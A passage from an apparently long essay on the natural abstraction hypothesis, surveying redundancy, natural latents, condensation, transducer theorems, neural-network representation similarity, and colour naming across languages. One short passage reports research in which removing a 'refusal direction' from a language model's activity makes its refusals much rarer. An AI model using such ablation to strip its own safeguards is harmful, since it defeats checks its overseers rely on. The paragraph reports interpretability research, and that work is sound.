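In the post's most interesting example, no single copy is reliable. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new piece. If a cut is typically off by 1 millimetre, a piece from the sixteenth generation will typically differ from the original by 4 millimetres. But the average length of all 65,536 pieces in that generation will typically be off by only about 1 millimetre. The average changes less and less from one generation to the next, so it becomes a deterministic constraint in the limit.

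A custom that many families pass on could last in the same way, even if every parent teaches it imperfectly. But the averaging works only if the errors are independent. A firm that rewards flattering accounts biases all its accountants in the same direction, so adding more accountants won't remove the bias.

The limit also makes the theorem too strict for most things that last. In the limit, knowing which room of the two-room flat the fly started in gives no information about which room it is in, so the room is not an abstraction by this standard. A firm's honesty is not one either, if an honest firm can become corrupt and a corrupt one can reform.

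### What many parts contain

In 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition based on redundancy. Any small patch of a gear is enough to estimate how fast the gear is turning, but not how a distant atom in it is jittering. To isolate the redundant information, he imagines erasing one variable, drawing a new value for it at random given all the others, and repeating this many times with other variables. That information is whatever can still be learned about the original state from the final one. If ten coins always match, the other nine determine each redrawn coin, so the side they show never changes, whereas redrawing a coin unrelated to the rest erases its original value.

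A summary that satisfies the long-distance definition should also satisfy the redrawing definition, because one redraw affects at most one link of a chain and the links further along still carry the summary. Wentworth only sketched this argument.

Redundancy has the same problem with limits. If the die that may be fair or loaded is rolled 1,000 times, redrawing one roll at a time will usually keep the number of sixes in the range expected of the original die for more than 10^30 redraws. But every count is possible, so the number of sixes will eventually enter the range expected of the other type. The redundant information is therefore zero in the limit, even though any sensible observer would say that the rolls reveal the type of die.

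The definition is also too broad. We can determine the gear's temperature as well as its speed from any patch, so we can also determine the speed multiplied by the square root of the temperature. Nobody has a word for that quantity, so redundancy cannot be sufficient for a natural abstraction, though it may be necessary.

### The 2023 reviews and what has changed since

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote the 2023 review that separated the claim of convergence from the mathematics of redundancy. They also fully proved two results that Wentworth had only sketched, the Telephone Theorem and a generalisation of a classical theorem of statistics. The second result shows that when a short summary contains all the information that many loosely connected variables carry about a model's parameters, most of those variables follow distributions of one convenient mathematical form. Wentworth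 had hoped to prove that redundant information has this form too, but he told the reviewers that his proof was wrong.

The reviewers objected that Wentworth's theorems dealt with infinite limits, although every mind and every system it models is finite, and that his definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables. They said the theory did not describe how a mind would encode an abstraction, and that several central claims had no supporting theorem. They doubted that alignment research needed such a theory first, since researchers studying the insides of neural networks were already making progress on whether different networks learn the same things. They also thought the writing was too informal, and worried that there had been no major experiment nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

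Wentworth agreed with much of this, including the complaints about limits, encoding and missing support. He defended the informality by arguing that precise proofs about the wrong definition waste effort. He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physical influences are local and so there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world into variables. One of the reviewers replied that physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, a reasonable description that mixes variables from all over the cloud.

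Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, published a shorter and harsher review the same month. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem, but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming whenever he looked at them closely. He thought the longer review was better than his own.

Later work has fully answered the complaint about limits. Wentworth and Lorell prove their translation theorems for finite systems and give explicit bounds on the error. Imprecision is also much less of a problem now that the main theorems have complete proofs and a computer has checked one of them. An earlier proof failed after it was announced, though, which suggests that the reviewers were right to insist on precision.

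No theorem yet shows that learners will form the concepts in question, so the complaint about missing support is only half answered. The account still depends on a choice of variables, but that dependence is now an explicit assumption. There has been little progress on encoding, as the example of Bob's encrypted picture shows.

### Concepts as a way to organise answers

Condensation, which Eisenstat published in 2025, starts from the problem of how to store information. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to keep the pile of fetched notebooks as light as possible for every combination of questions.

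The best arrangement puts whatever several answers have in common into its own notebook. If questions about fluids and animal populations both involve differential equations, one notebook on differential equations should have both tags. A typical question then requires only a small part of what is stored, a property Demski (2026) calls "local relevance" in *Condensation and relevance*. Ordinary compression would not help here, since a clerk usually has to unpack a whole compressed file to find one fact.

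In the formal version, the answers are given variables X₁ to Xₙ, and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent variable Y_S has a scope S, the set of givens it helps to reconstruct, and the latents that have a given in their scope must together determine it. For a set of questions A, the *conditioned score* is

score(A) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T whose scope T contains S and more),

where the sum covers every scope S that overlaps A. The conditioning allows a specialised notebook to rely on the general ones, which the clerk will have fetched anyway. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers themselves. If it equals that entropy for every A, the arrangement is a *perfect condensation*.

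Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives an example in which a coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so a question about the first two requires 4 bits, although they contain only 3 bits of information because they share a topic. Storing the topic once, with all three words in its scope, and one further bit for each word lets every question be answered with the minimum number of bits. If the topic's scope leaves out the first word, a question about the first two requires 4 bits again, so the scope is as much a part of the concept as the content.

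### When two well-organised minds agree

Eisenstat proved that if two agents have perfect condensations of the same givens, then for any scope S, everything each agent stores at S and at larger scopes determines everything the other stores there. He also proved an approximate version for agents whose arrangements are good but not perfect.

This generalises the agreement between natural latents. The two pictures with green lines in common have a perfect condensation in which the green pattern has both pictures in its scope and each set of purple lines has only one. With more than two givens, condensation can also represent concepts at several levels. If the givens are reports by a firm's staff, one latent might represent the standards of the whole firm and others the habits of each department. A single natural latent over all the reports would leave out the departments' habits.

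But the requirements are just as demanding. In a perfect condensation, each given in a latent's scope must determine that latent by itself, which is the redundancy condition again. For example, a single report would have to reveal how honest the whole firm is. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes a weaker standard, under which any sufficiently large group of givens in the scope must nearly determine the latent. The number of latents must also be limited, and groups of latents must be nearly independent once one knows the more general latents they share. If the scopes also differ enough from one another, Eisenstat expects the two agents' concepts to match one to one.

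When the scopes are less distinct, he expects a looser match in which a few of one agent's concepts determine each concept of the other. His example is a random walk, in which a point moves randomly up or down at each step. Two observers might summarise the same walk by noting its position at different moments. Each can estimate any of the other's recorded positions fairly well, though not exactly, from a few of their own. He treats this looser match as an open problem, along with finding realistic examples to which the theorems apply.

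Some data have no good condensation. Take the two coins from earlier, both fair, and let the third given be whether they match. Any two of the three givens contain 2 bits of information, and so do all three together, so a perfect condensation can store only 2 bits in total and none of them in a latent that serves one given alone. Answering a question about the first coin should require fetching only 1 bit. The other bit must then be in latents that the clerk does not fetch, and those can serve only the second coin and the match together. By the same argument, each of the other two pairs must also have a bit of its own. That makes 3 bits, which contradicts the total of 2. The builder's promises can have the same structure.

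Demski also criticises condensation for ignoring the computation needed to produce an answer once the clerk has the notebooks. He finds it artificial that clerks must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, although the results depend on this rule. He suggests reading the givens as questions that interest the agent. This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because the theorem then applies only to agents with the same questions. A bank and a monastery, for example, might each organise their knowledge very well but share no concept of thrift because they have different questions.

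Condensation also doesn't settle which quantities should have their own names. It merges all latents with the same scope, so the speed and temperature of the gear would form a single latent if every given depended on both. They separate only if some givens depend on one and not the other, as a thermometer reading depends on temperature but not speed. Likewise, kindness and honesty would count as two concepts only if they explained different things.

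The score can at least be computed. In Kirchner's experiments, features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a neural network's activity into many rarely active patterns, scored better than randomly chosen features on artificial data and on openings of children's stories. On the artificial data they came 86% of the way to the best possible score. But Kirchner did not test the claim that matters here, that two separately made sets of features with good scores contain the same concepts.

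### Models that include actions

Alice and Bob in the earlier theorems only observe. Most agents also want to predict the effects of their actions, and *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies models for doing this. A *transducer* has a set of hidden states and takes an action as input at each step. Its current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next output and the next state. The transducer's *interface* consists of the output probabilities for every possible sequence of actions, without the hidden states.

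One of his examples is a machine with two buttons. "Continue" prints the current digit and switches to the other, so repeated presses print 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. "Stay" prints the current digit without switching. Two hidden states are enough to model this machine. A redundant model could use four, and merging them in pairs would give the smaller model without changing any prediction. A map that merges states like this and preserves every one-step probability is an example of a *homomorphism*. An approximate homomorphism may get the one-step probabilities wrong by up to ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

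Transducers that predict the same process well don't always simplify to the same small model. If they did, agents who had learned the process would share at least that much structure. Cifuentes found a simple interface for which, whatever small model one proposes, some transducer predicts the process perfectly but has no map onto that model with an error below 1/2, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Allowing approximations therefore doesn't solve the problem, and two agents need some similarity besides good predictions to ensure that they share structure.

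One possible similarity is linearity. In a *linear transducer*, the state is a list of numbers. A matrix updates the list after each action and output, and a weighted sum of the list gives the probability of everything seen so far. The numbers in the list can be negative, so they need not be probabilities. One builds the smallest such model from a table with a row for every possible past and a column for every possible future, where each entry is the probability of that past and future together. If finitely many rows are independent and all the others are weighted sums of them, the state needs only as many numbers as there are independent rows, which is two for the machine with two buttons.

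Cifuentes proved that if two interfaces differ by at most a small ε for action sequences of any length, a linear map takes the smallest linear model of one to that of the other with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends only on the process being mapped onto. For the two-button machine, Γ can be 3, so if an agent's predictions are within 1% of the machine's, its smallest linear model translates into the machine's with an error of at most 6%.

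The condition on sequences of any length is much stronger than it looks. Suppose one agent thinks the machine never misprints and another thinks it misprints one digit in a million. Over ten million presses, the second agent is almost certain there will be a misprint, so their predictions differ almost completely and the theorem no longer applies. Yet the two agents obviously understand the machine in the same way.

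The theorem also relates the whole state of one model to the whole state of the other. Two minimal linear models of the same process can differ by any invertible change of coordinates, so a number that measures honesty in one model might be a mixture of honesty, size and debt in the other. Somebody who has worked out the map between the models can recover the information about honesty, but this doesn't show that both agents have honesty as a concept.

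Cifuentes's other positive result is about *predictive transducers*, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what the history of actions and outputs already gives. The smallest predictive transducer has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same expectations. It is unique for a given interface but can be fragile. Two interfaces can differ by less than one part in a million, yet every map from one's smallest predictive transducer to the other's can have an error of at least 1/2. This happens because the two processes can behave quite differently after very rare histories.

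To exclude such cases, Cifuentes requires the predictions to be close after every possible history, however unlikely. If the predictions differ by less than half the gap between the two most similar states, there is again an approximate map between the models. This condition is hard to meet for agents who learn from experience. Two people may expect the same of a colleague on every ordinary day but disagree about what she would do if someone offered her a large bribe, so their models of her character need not match.

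The paper was written to explain why separately trained neural networks develop similar representations. Its theorems apply to networks only if they contain the right kind of transducers. Experiments have found partial evidence of predictive transducers. Nobody had found linear ones when the paper appeared, although Cifuentes considers them the more natural fit for a neural network.

### How the theories compare

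| Theory | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone Theorem | Each step of a chain depends only on the one before | Conserved quantities carry all the information that survives in the limit | None |
| Redundant information | A fixed division of the world into variables | A definition of what many parts contain; the link to the Telephone Theorem is only a sketch | None |
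| Natural latents | Same parts and same predictions; one latent is redundant and the other mediates | The mediating latent nearly determines the redundant one | None |
| Condensation | Same givens, which both agents organise almost perfectly | What the agents store at each scope and above nearly matches | None |
| Linear transducers | Close predictions for action sequences of any length; smallest models with finitely many numbers | An approximate linear map between whole states | As inputs |
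| Predictive transducers | Close predictions after every possible history; clearly distinct states | An approximate map between states | As inputs |

Only the transducer results cover what happens when an agent intervenes, so they are the closest of these theories to Grietzer's proposal. One could describe a firm as a transducer whose actions are one accountant's truthful or flattering reports and whose outputs are her colleagues' reports. If truthful reports make later truthful reports by others more likely, a good model of the firm needs a hidden state that tracks this effect. Two observers who agreed closely enough about the effects of every course of action would then have states that translate into each other.

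However, the actions in a transducer come from outside the model. The model predicts what would follow if the accountant told the truth for ten years, but it doesn't explain why she would, or how ten years of rewards for flattery might change her. None of these theories can represent a commitment, because none represents the agent who chooses the actions.

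## What measurements on neural networks show

None of the theorems shows that learners will form the same concepts. Neural networks are convenient for checking this because researchers can read every number a network computes. They can give two separately trained networks the same inputs and see whether their representations are alike.

Researchers compare neural networks by how each one arranges a whole set of items, because the individual numbers in their representations are not comparable. One network may represent a word with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other.

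### Three ways to compare two networks

Suppose networks A and B each represent six words with a single number.

| | apple | pear | hammer | saw | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of an item's k closest items that are the same in both networks, averaged over all items. With k = 1 the overlap here is 1, because apple and pear, hammer and saw, and dog and cat are nearest neighbours in both networks. With k = 2 it is 0.5, because the second-closest word always differs. For two unrelated arrangements of n items, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), which is 0.2 for these six words when k = 1.

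*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' numbers, with one row per item, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or evenly rescaled copy of the other. With one number per item it is simply the square of the correlation, which is 0.25 here. The two networks match perfectly on closest pairs but poorly overall, because the tools and the animals have changed places.

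Researchers can also *translate* by fitting a map that turns A's numbers into B's. The best straight-line map accounts for only 25% of the variation in B, whereas a lookup table would reproduce B perfectly. Successful translation therefore means little unless the map is simple or also works on items left out of the fitting. In *model stitching*, researchers feed the output of one network's early layers through a simple map into another network's later layers, and test whether the combined network still performs its task.

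### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Recent work starts from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are the shadows here.

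"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those which did well on a standard set of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than those which did badly. It then compared vision networks with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, it found the pictures that a vision network represented most similarly to the picture and the captions that a language model represented most similarly to the caption, and measured how far these two sets of neighbours overlapped. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. Most of the vision networks had trained without text. The CLIP models, which had learned from pictures and text together, matched the language models more closely.

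Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. They also give an idealised argument. Suppose every event in the world leaves exactly one trace in each medium, such as one picture and one sentence. Then the quantity

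log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

which measures how much more often events a and b occur together than they would by chance, is the same in every medium. Its average is the mutual information defined earlier. Some common training methods push a network to arrange items according to this quantity, so with enough data and capacity all such networks would end up with the same arrangement, apart from a rotation.

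The assumption of one trace per event is false for pictures and captions, since a caption leaves out most of what the picture shows. Huh and colleagues accept that such missing information may limit convergence. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

The effect is also smaller than the name suggests. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement on 1,024 captioned pictures with the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With k = 10, the overlap was 0.135, about 14 times the chance level. On average, a picture and its caption shared only one or two of their ten nearest neighbours.

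### Translation without paired examples

If two networks arrange things in the same way, one should be able to match them without knowing which points correspond, like two unlabelled maps of the same coast. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys attempts to do this. One is vec2vec, which Jha and colleagues published in 2025. It translates embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole texts, from one language model's space to another's without paired examples or access to the original texts. The translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Jha and colleagues could use the translated embeddings to infer facts about the texts and partly reconstruct them.

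Matching pictures with words is harder. Schnaus and colleagues paired ten categories of pictures with their names using only the similarities among the pictures and among the names, and got up to 100% right in a small test. A classifier built on the same idea reached 51.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. Koepke and colleagues object that such successes come from restricted data sets and do not carry over to realistic collections of images and text. This seems right, because even a rough arrangement is enough to tell ten categories apart.

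Even a rough arrangement may be very useful to a learner. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner a few links between words and pictures, then showed it two new words and two new pictures. It chose the correct pairing about 80% of the time with 21 known links and about 90% with 83, while guessing would give 50%. This offers one answer to Wentworth's question about how babies learn words from so few examples. Similarities among the things a child has already seen, and among the words the child has already heard, may help narrow down what a new word means.

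Ramidi and Scharp conclude that embeddings from different languages and media have a common structure, which they call the Representational Alignment Hypothesis. They defend only this claim, and not the further claims that the structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, or that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They reject the last of these. In both English and Portuguese embeddings, the word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents, even though dragons do not exist. They add that many philosophers think words such as "good" and "ought" do not describe anything fundamental, and some think they do not describe the world at all. A shared representation of "kind" would therefore not show whether kindness is a feature of the world or only of how people talk about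 it.

### How much of the agreement is real

A similarity score can rise with the size of the networks even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. When a network represents each item with many numbers and there are few items, the similarity score CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper networks have more chances to score well by luck.

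Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then recompute the highest score many times. If τ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, a raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the Wikipedia pictures. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The exact distances between neighbouring items also differed between models. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

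The evidence against global convergence is weaker than it looks, because calibration can remove a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if another pair produced the best real score. If this chance level grows faster than the score from one model to the next, calibration can reverse the trend even though the representations are the same. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, averaged over 17 vision networks.

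| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when the layer was fixed in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end. Global convergence is therefore still an open question. But none of these trends is very solid. Two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend. In the BLOOMZ family, changing only the normalisation used before comparing middle layers moved the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

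The local agreement is also fairly coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some count as neighbours only because the collection contains nothing closer. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2's and OpenLLaMA's neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbour might now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same model of car. When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed about the same at every collection size.

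Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, so at least part of the drop comes from the change of scale. But two networks with the same arrangement would also pass the finer test. In Koepke's enlarged collections, pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. In Shi's experiments with up to 16,384 pictures, two copies of one language model trained from different random starting points showed almost no drop.

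Vision and language models most likely share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this difference. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for a set of labelled photographs, and agreement improved until the captions reached about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. At that length, vision and language models agreed about the full ordering of distances only 51–58% as much as two vision networks did. Better language models may not close the gap. Among 55 language models, recent ones with higher scores on reasoning tests matched the vision model DINOv2 less closely than the earlier trend predicted.

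This is less damaging to the natural abstraction hypothesis than to the Platonic one. Wentworth's claim is about high-level summaries, so he can accept that a network trained on pictures and one trained on text both distinguish cars from dogs but sort cars differently. But kindness and politeness are probably about as similar as two kinds of car, so these results give little reason to expect separately trained systems to distinguish them in the same way.

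### Similar representations, different reasoning

The comparisons so far use pictures and captions, which do not require the models to work anything out. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) instead tested 16 language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Most of the analysis compared the 14 smaller models in pairs.

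Usama and Chang found that 14 models had more similar representations on questions most of them got wrong than on questions most of them got right. The average CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four models got right and 0.830 on those that at least ten got right. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the harder questions, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. If models become alike by representing the world accurately, we would expect the opposite. Usama and Chang suggest that on hard questions the models spread their attention over the whole text instead of focusing on particular words, which makes their representations more uniform.

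The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang propose that arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways, so models that succeed must work similarly. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, but it predicts the same reversal in formal logic, which could be tested. If they are right, success produces similar representations only where the task leaves little choice of method. Deciding what would be kind seems more like answering common-sense questions than doing arithmetic.

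Usama and Chang also divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that the models read questions similarly but produce answers differently. The drop must depend heavily on where one divides the model, since they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. They also used raw CKA on only about 200 questions in each difficulty group, and Gröger and colleagues found that chance agreement can be high under such conditions. The claim that the models reason differently is plausible, but these results do not establish it.

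Training made the language models less alike. Their average CKA fell from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612 after training, and their nearest-neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. High similarity between two language models is therefore not by itself evidence that they have learned the same thing.

### Four explanations for the similarity

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. It argues that similarity depends on the inputs researchers choose for the comparison as well as on the networks, so the networks' ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The main candidate explanations are a shared world, shared human-made data, shared architecture and shared ecological constraints.

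Huh proposes that networks become alike because they are all learning about the same reality. The best evidence for this would be a network that learned from data no person had selected, described or recorded for human eyes and ears, and that still came to resemble ordinary networks as it improved. Nobody has done this experiment on a large scale. If Huh is right, the remaining differences between networks should also look like random errors and shrink as the networks improve. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict the same environment develop similar representations, though architecture limits the similarity somewhat. Because the networks all learned from the same environment, the result doesn't show whether the similarity comes from the world or from the data.

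Ramidi and Scharp think networks share a common structure, including the place of dragons in it, because they learn from data made by people, who photograph and write about the same things and mention together what they experience together. Even a photograph reflects human choices, since cameras record the wavelengths people can see, usually from human eye level. Usama and Chang cite work by Li and colleagues, which found that overlap in data sets and tasks is one cause of similarity. Ramidi and Scharp propose training networks in a simulated world where researchers know all the facts. Researchers could then write captions that consistently misdescribe that world, for instance by always mentioning storms together with red houses when the two are unrelated. If a language model trained on these captions put storms near red houses and a vision network did not, similarity would depend on what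 people say about the world and not only on the world.

Most large models have similar designs and training methods, which may be why their representations are alike. If so, untrained models should already be similar, as Usama and Chang found, and models with very different designs should differ even after learning from the same data. Gröger's calibration does not test for this. Two untrained language models may both give similar representations to similar sentences, and because shuffling the sentences would destroy that match, it would pass the calibration. However, architecture alone poorly explains the overlap between vision and language models, since a picture of a dog and the word "dog" have almost nothing in common until a network has learned something about each.

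Training methods also affect how similar networks' representations are. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. With ordinary training, none of 500 pairs of runs had similar enough distances or neighbours to pass their tests, even in the limit of unlimited data. When they added a standard penalty on large weights, the runs reliably agreed. In this setting, the penalty determines which of many equally good representations a network learns, so some of the similarity between real networks may come from training practices that engineers share.

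*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the biological idea of an *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but they do not see red. On this hypothesis, systems develop similar representations where their senses, goals, resources and surroundings impose similar demands, and different ones elsewhere. The differences should be systematic and useful rather than random. Bosch and colleagues point out that most vision networks rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. They think present networks resemble one another, and human brains, because researchers have built nearly all of them around human data and purposes.

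One could test the Umwelt hypothesis by training several networks in the same simulated world, on the same data, but with different goals. If the networks formed a separate cluster for each goal, and the clusters stayed apart as the networks grew, neither the shared world nor the shared data could explain the differences. If the clusters merged, that would count against the hypothesis. It is otherwise rather hard to refute, because Bosch and colleagues count training data and architecture among the constraints, so almost any pattern of similarity would fit unless they said beforehand which constraints matter.

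Current evidence mostly rules out chance, and it makes architecture an unlikely explanation for the overlap between vision and language models. It doesn't show whether the overlap comes from the shared world, human-made data or human purposes, since nearly all the comparisons use photographs people took and text people wrote. This uncertainty may not matter much to someone who only wants an AI system to understand the word "honesty", since the system will learn from human text anyway, but it matters a great deal for the claim that very different minds would arrive at the concept independently.

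### Whether a particular concept is shared and used

All these scores are averages over many items. If two networks gave the same neighbours to 1,000 of 1,024 items and completely different ones to the other 24, all of which concern honesty, their nearest-neighbour overlap would still be about 0.98. CKA can also stay high despite such a difference, because a few broad patterns dominate it. In Koepke's comparison, three patterns carried 80% of its weight. A low score is also uninformative about a single concept, since two networks could both represent honesty and arrange everything else differently.

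The scores also don't measure whether one agent's variable determines another's, which is what the translation theorems are about. In the six-word example, each network's number determines the other's exactly, but CKA is only 0.25.

Even if researchers find a matching pattern in two networks, they may not know what it represents. A pattern that is active whenever a text contains an honest statement might represent honesty or "honest or confidently worded". If the test texts contain no confident lies, both descriptions fit. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, perhaps one based on how a system uses it in a task. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) adds that two networks could share an internal distinction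 that matches no human concept. Researchers could then locate the pattern and measure its effects without being able to say what it means.

Finding out whether a representation guides action requires changing it and seeing what happens. Usama and Chang did this with information about whether a model's answer would be correct. A classifier trained on one model correctly predicted whether another model's answers were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the information, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the answers changed. The lower figure comes from the only five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly. Their method would also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. The experiment is therefore more useful as a warning that models can contain information they hardly use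 than as evidence of how common this is.

Other interventions have had much larger effects. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction in a language model's activity associated with refusing requests. Removing it made refusals much rarer, and adding it made them more common. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* reports that, for several pairs of good networks, a simple map between their representations preserved the ability to plan, so what they shared was enough to guide action. Usama and Chang cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear maps transferred changes in behaviour between language models.

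The natural next step would be to find a direction for honesty in one model, translate it into another trained on very different data, and test whether adding it makes the second model more honest. Success would be better evidence of a shared concept than any average score. But it would show only the effect of an experimenter adding the direction, and the second model might stop using it once its training began to reward flattering answers.

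## What human languages and moral codes have in common

Neural networks may form similar concepts only because most of them learn from human data. Some human societies developed their vocabularies and rules of conduct with little contact, so comparing them partly tests whether separate groups arrive at the same concepts. The evidence is much better for descriptive concepts such as colours than for normative ones such as fairness.

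### How languages divide up colours

Colours shade into one another, and speakers of different languages divide them in different places. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, tested whether these divisions are all efficient. They used data from American English, but most of their data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips.

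In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. The speaker's meaning M is a distribution over similar colours, centred on one chip, because people cannot reliably tell very similar colours apart. The *complexity* of a vocabulary is I(M; W), the mutual information between M and the word W. Its *accuracy* is I(W; U), the information that the word gives about the colour U.

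A language with a single word for all colours has zero complexity and zero accuracy. If speakers needed all 330 chips equally often, a separate word for each would have a complexity of about 8.4 bits. Between these extremes, it is more accurate to give neighbouring colours the same word than to scatter each word over the whole chart. The most efficient vocabulary minimises

I(M; W) − β I(W; U),

where β is the value of accuracy relative to simplicity. The best vocabularies for all values of β form a limit that no language can beat.

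The languages missed this limit by only 0.18 bits on average. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, just above 1, the value at which a single word for all colours would be best. These figures depend on how often people need to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from the naming data. When they assumed that people need to talk about all colours equally often, the average gap rose to 0.24 bits.

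Being close to the limit would mean little if almost any sensible vocabulary came close. To check this, the researchers made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting its categories around the colour wheel. Of the real languages, 93% were more efficient than all of their variants, and the rest were more efficient than most of theirs. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* reproduced the main result with a new implementation of the model.

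This is good evidence that colour categories are not arbitrary, but it does not show that all languages have the same ones. As β rises, new categories gradually appear in the best vocabularies. Agarabi and Dyimini, for example, have six main categories each, but speakers of Dyimini agree on a blue category that is only beginning to emerge in Agarabi. The model also doesn't perfectly match the order in which categories appear. It predicts that yellow comes first, but the simplest languages in the survey have words for black, white and red and no dominant yellow category.

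Even members of one community may not share colour terms. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The Hadza had no name for many colours and agreed little on the names of most others. When the researchers analysed the whole community's use of colour terms, the familiar categories appeared, but only in an early form.

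### Whether the categories depend on human eyes

Zaslavsky and colleagues used a model of human colour perception to measure how similar colours are. Bees see a different range of colours, so a vocabulary that was equally efficient for bees would presumably have different categories.

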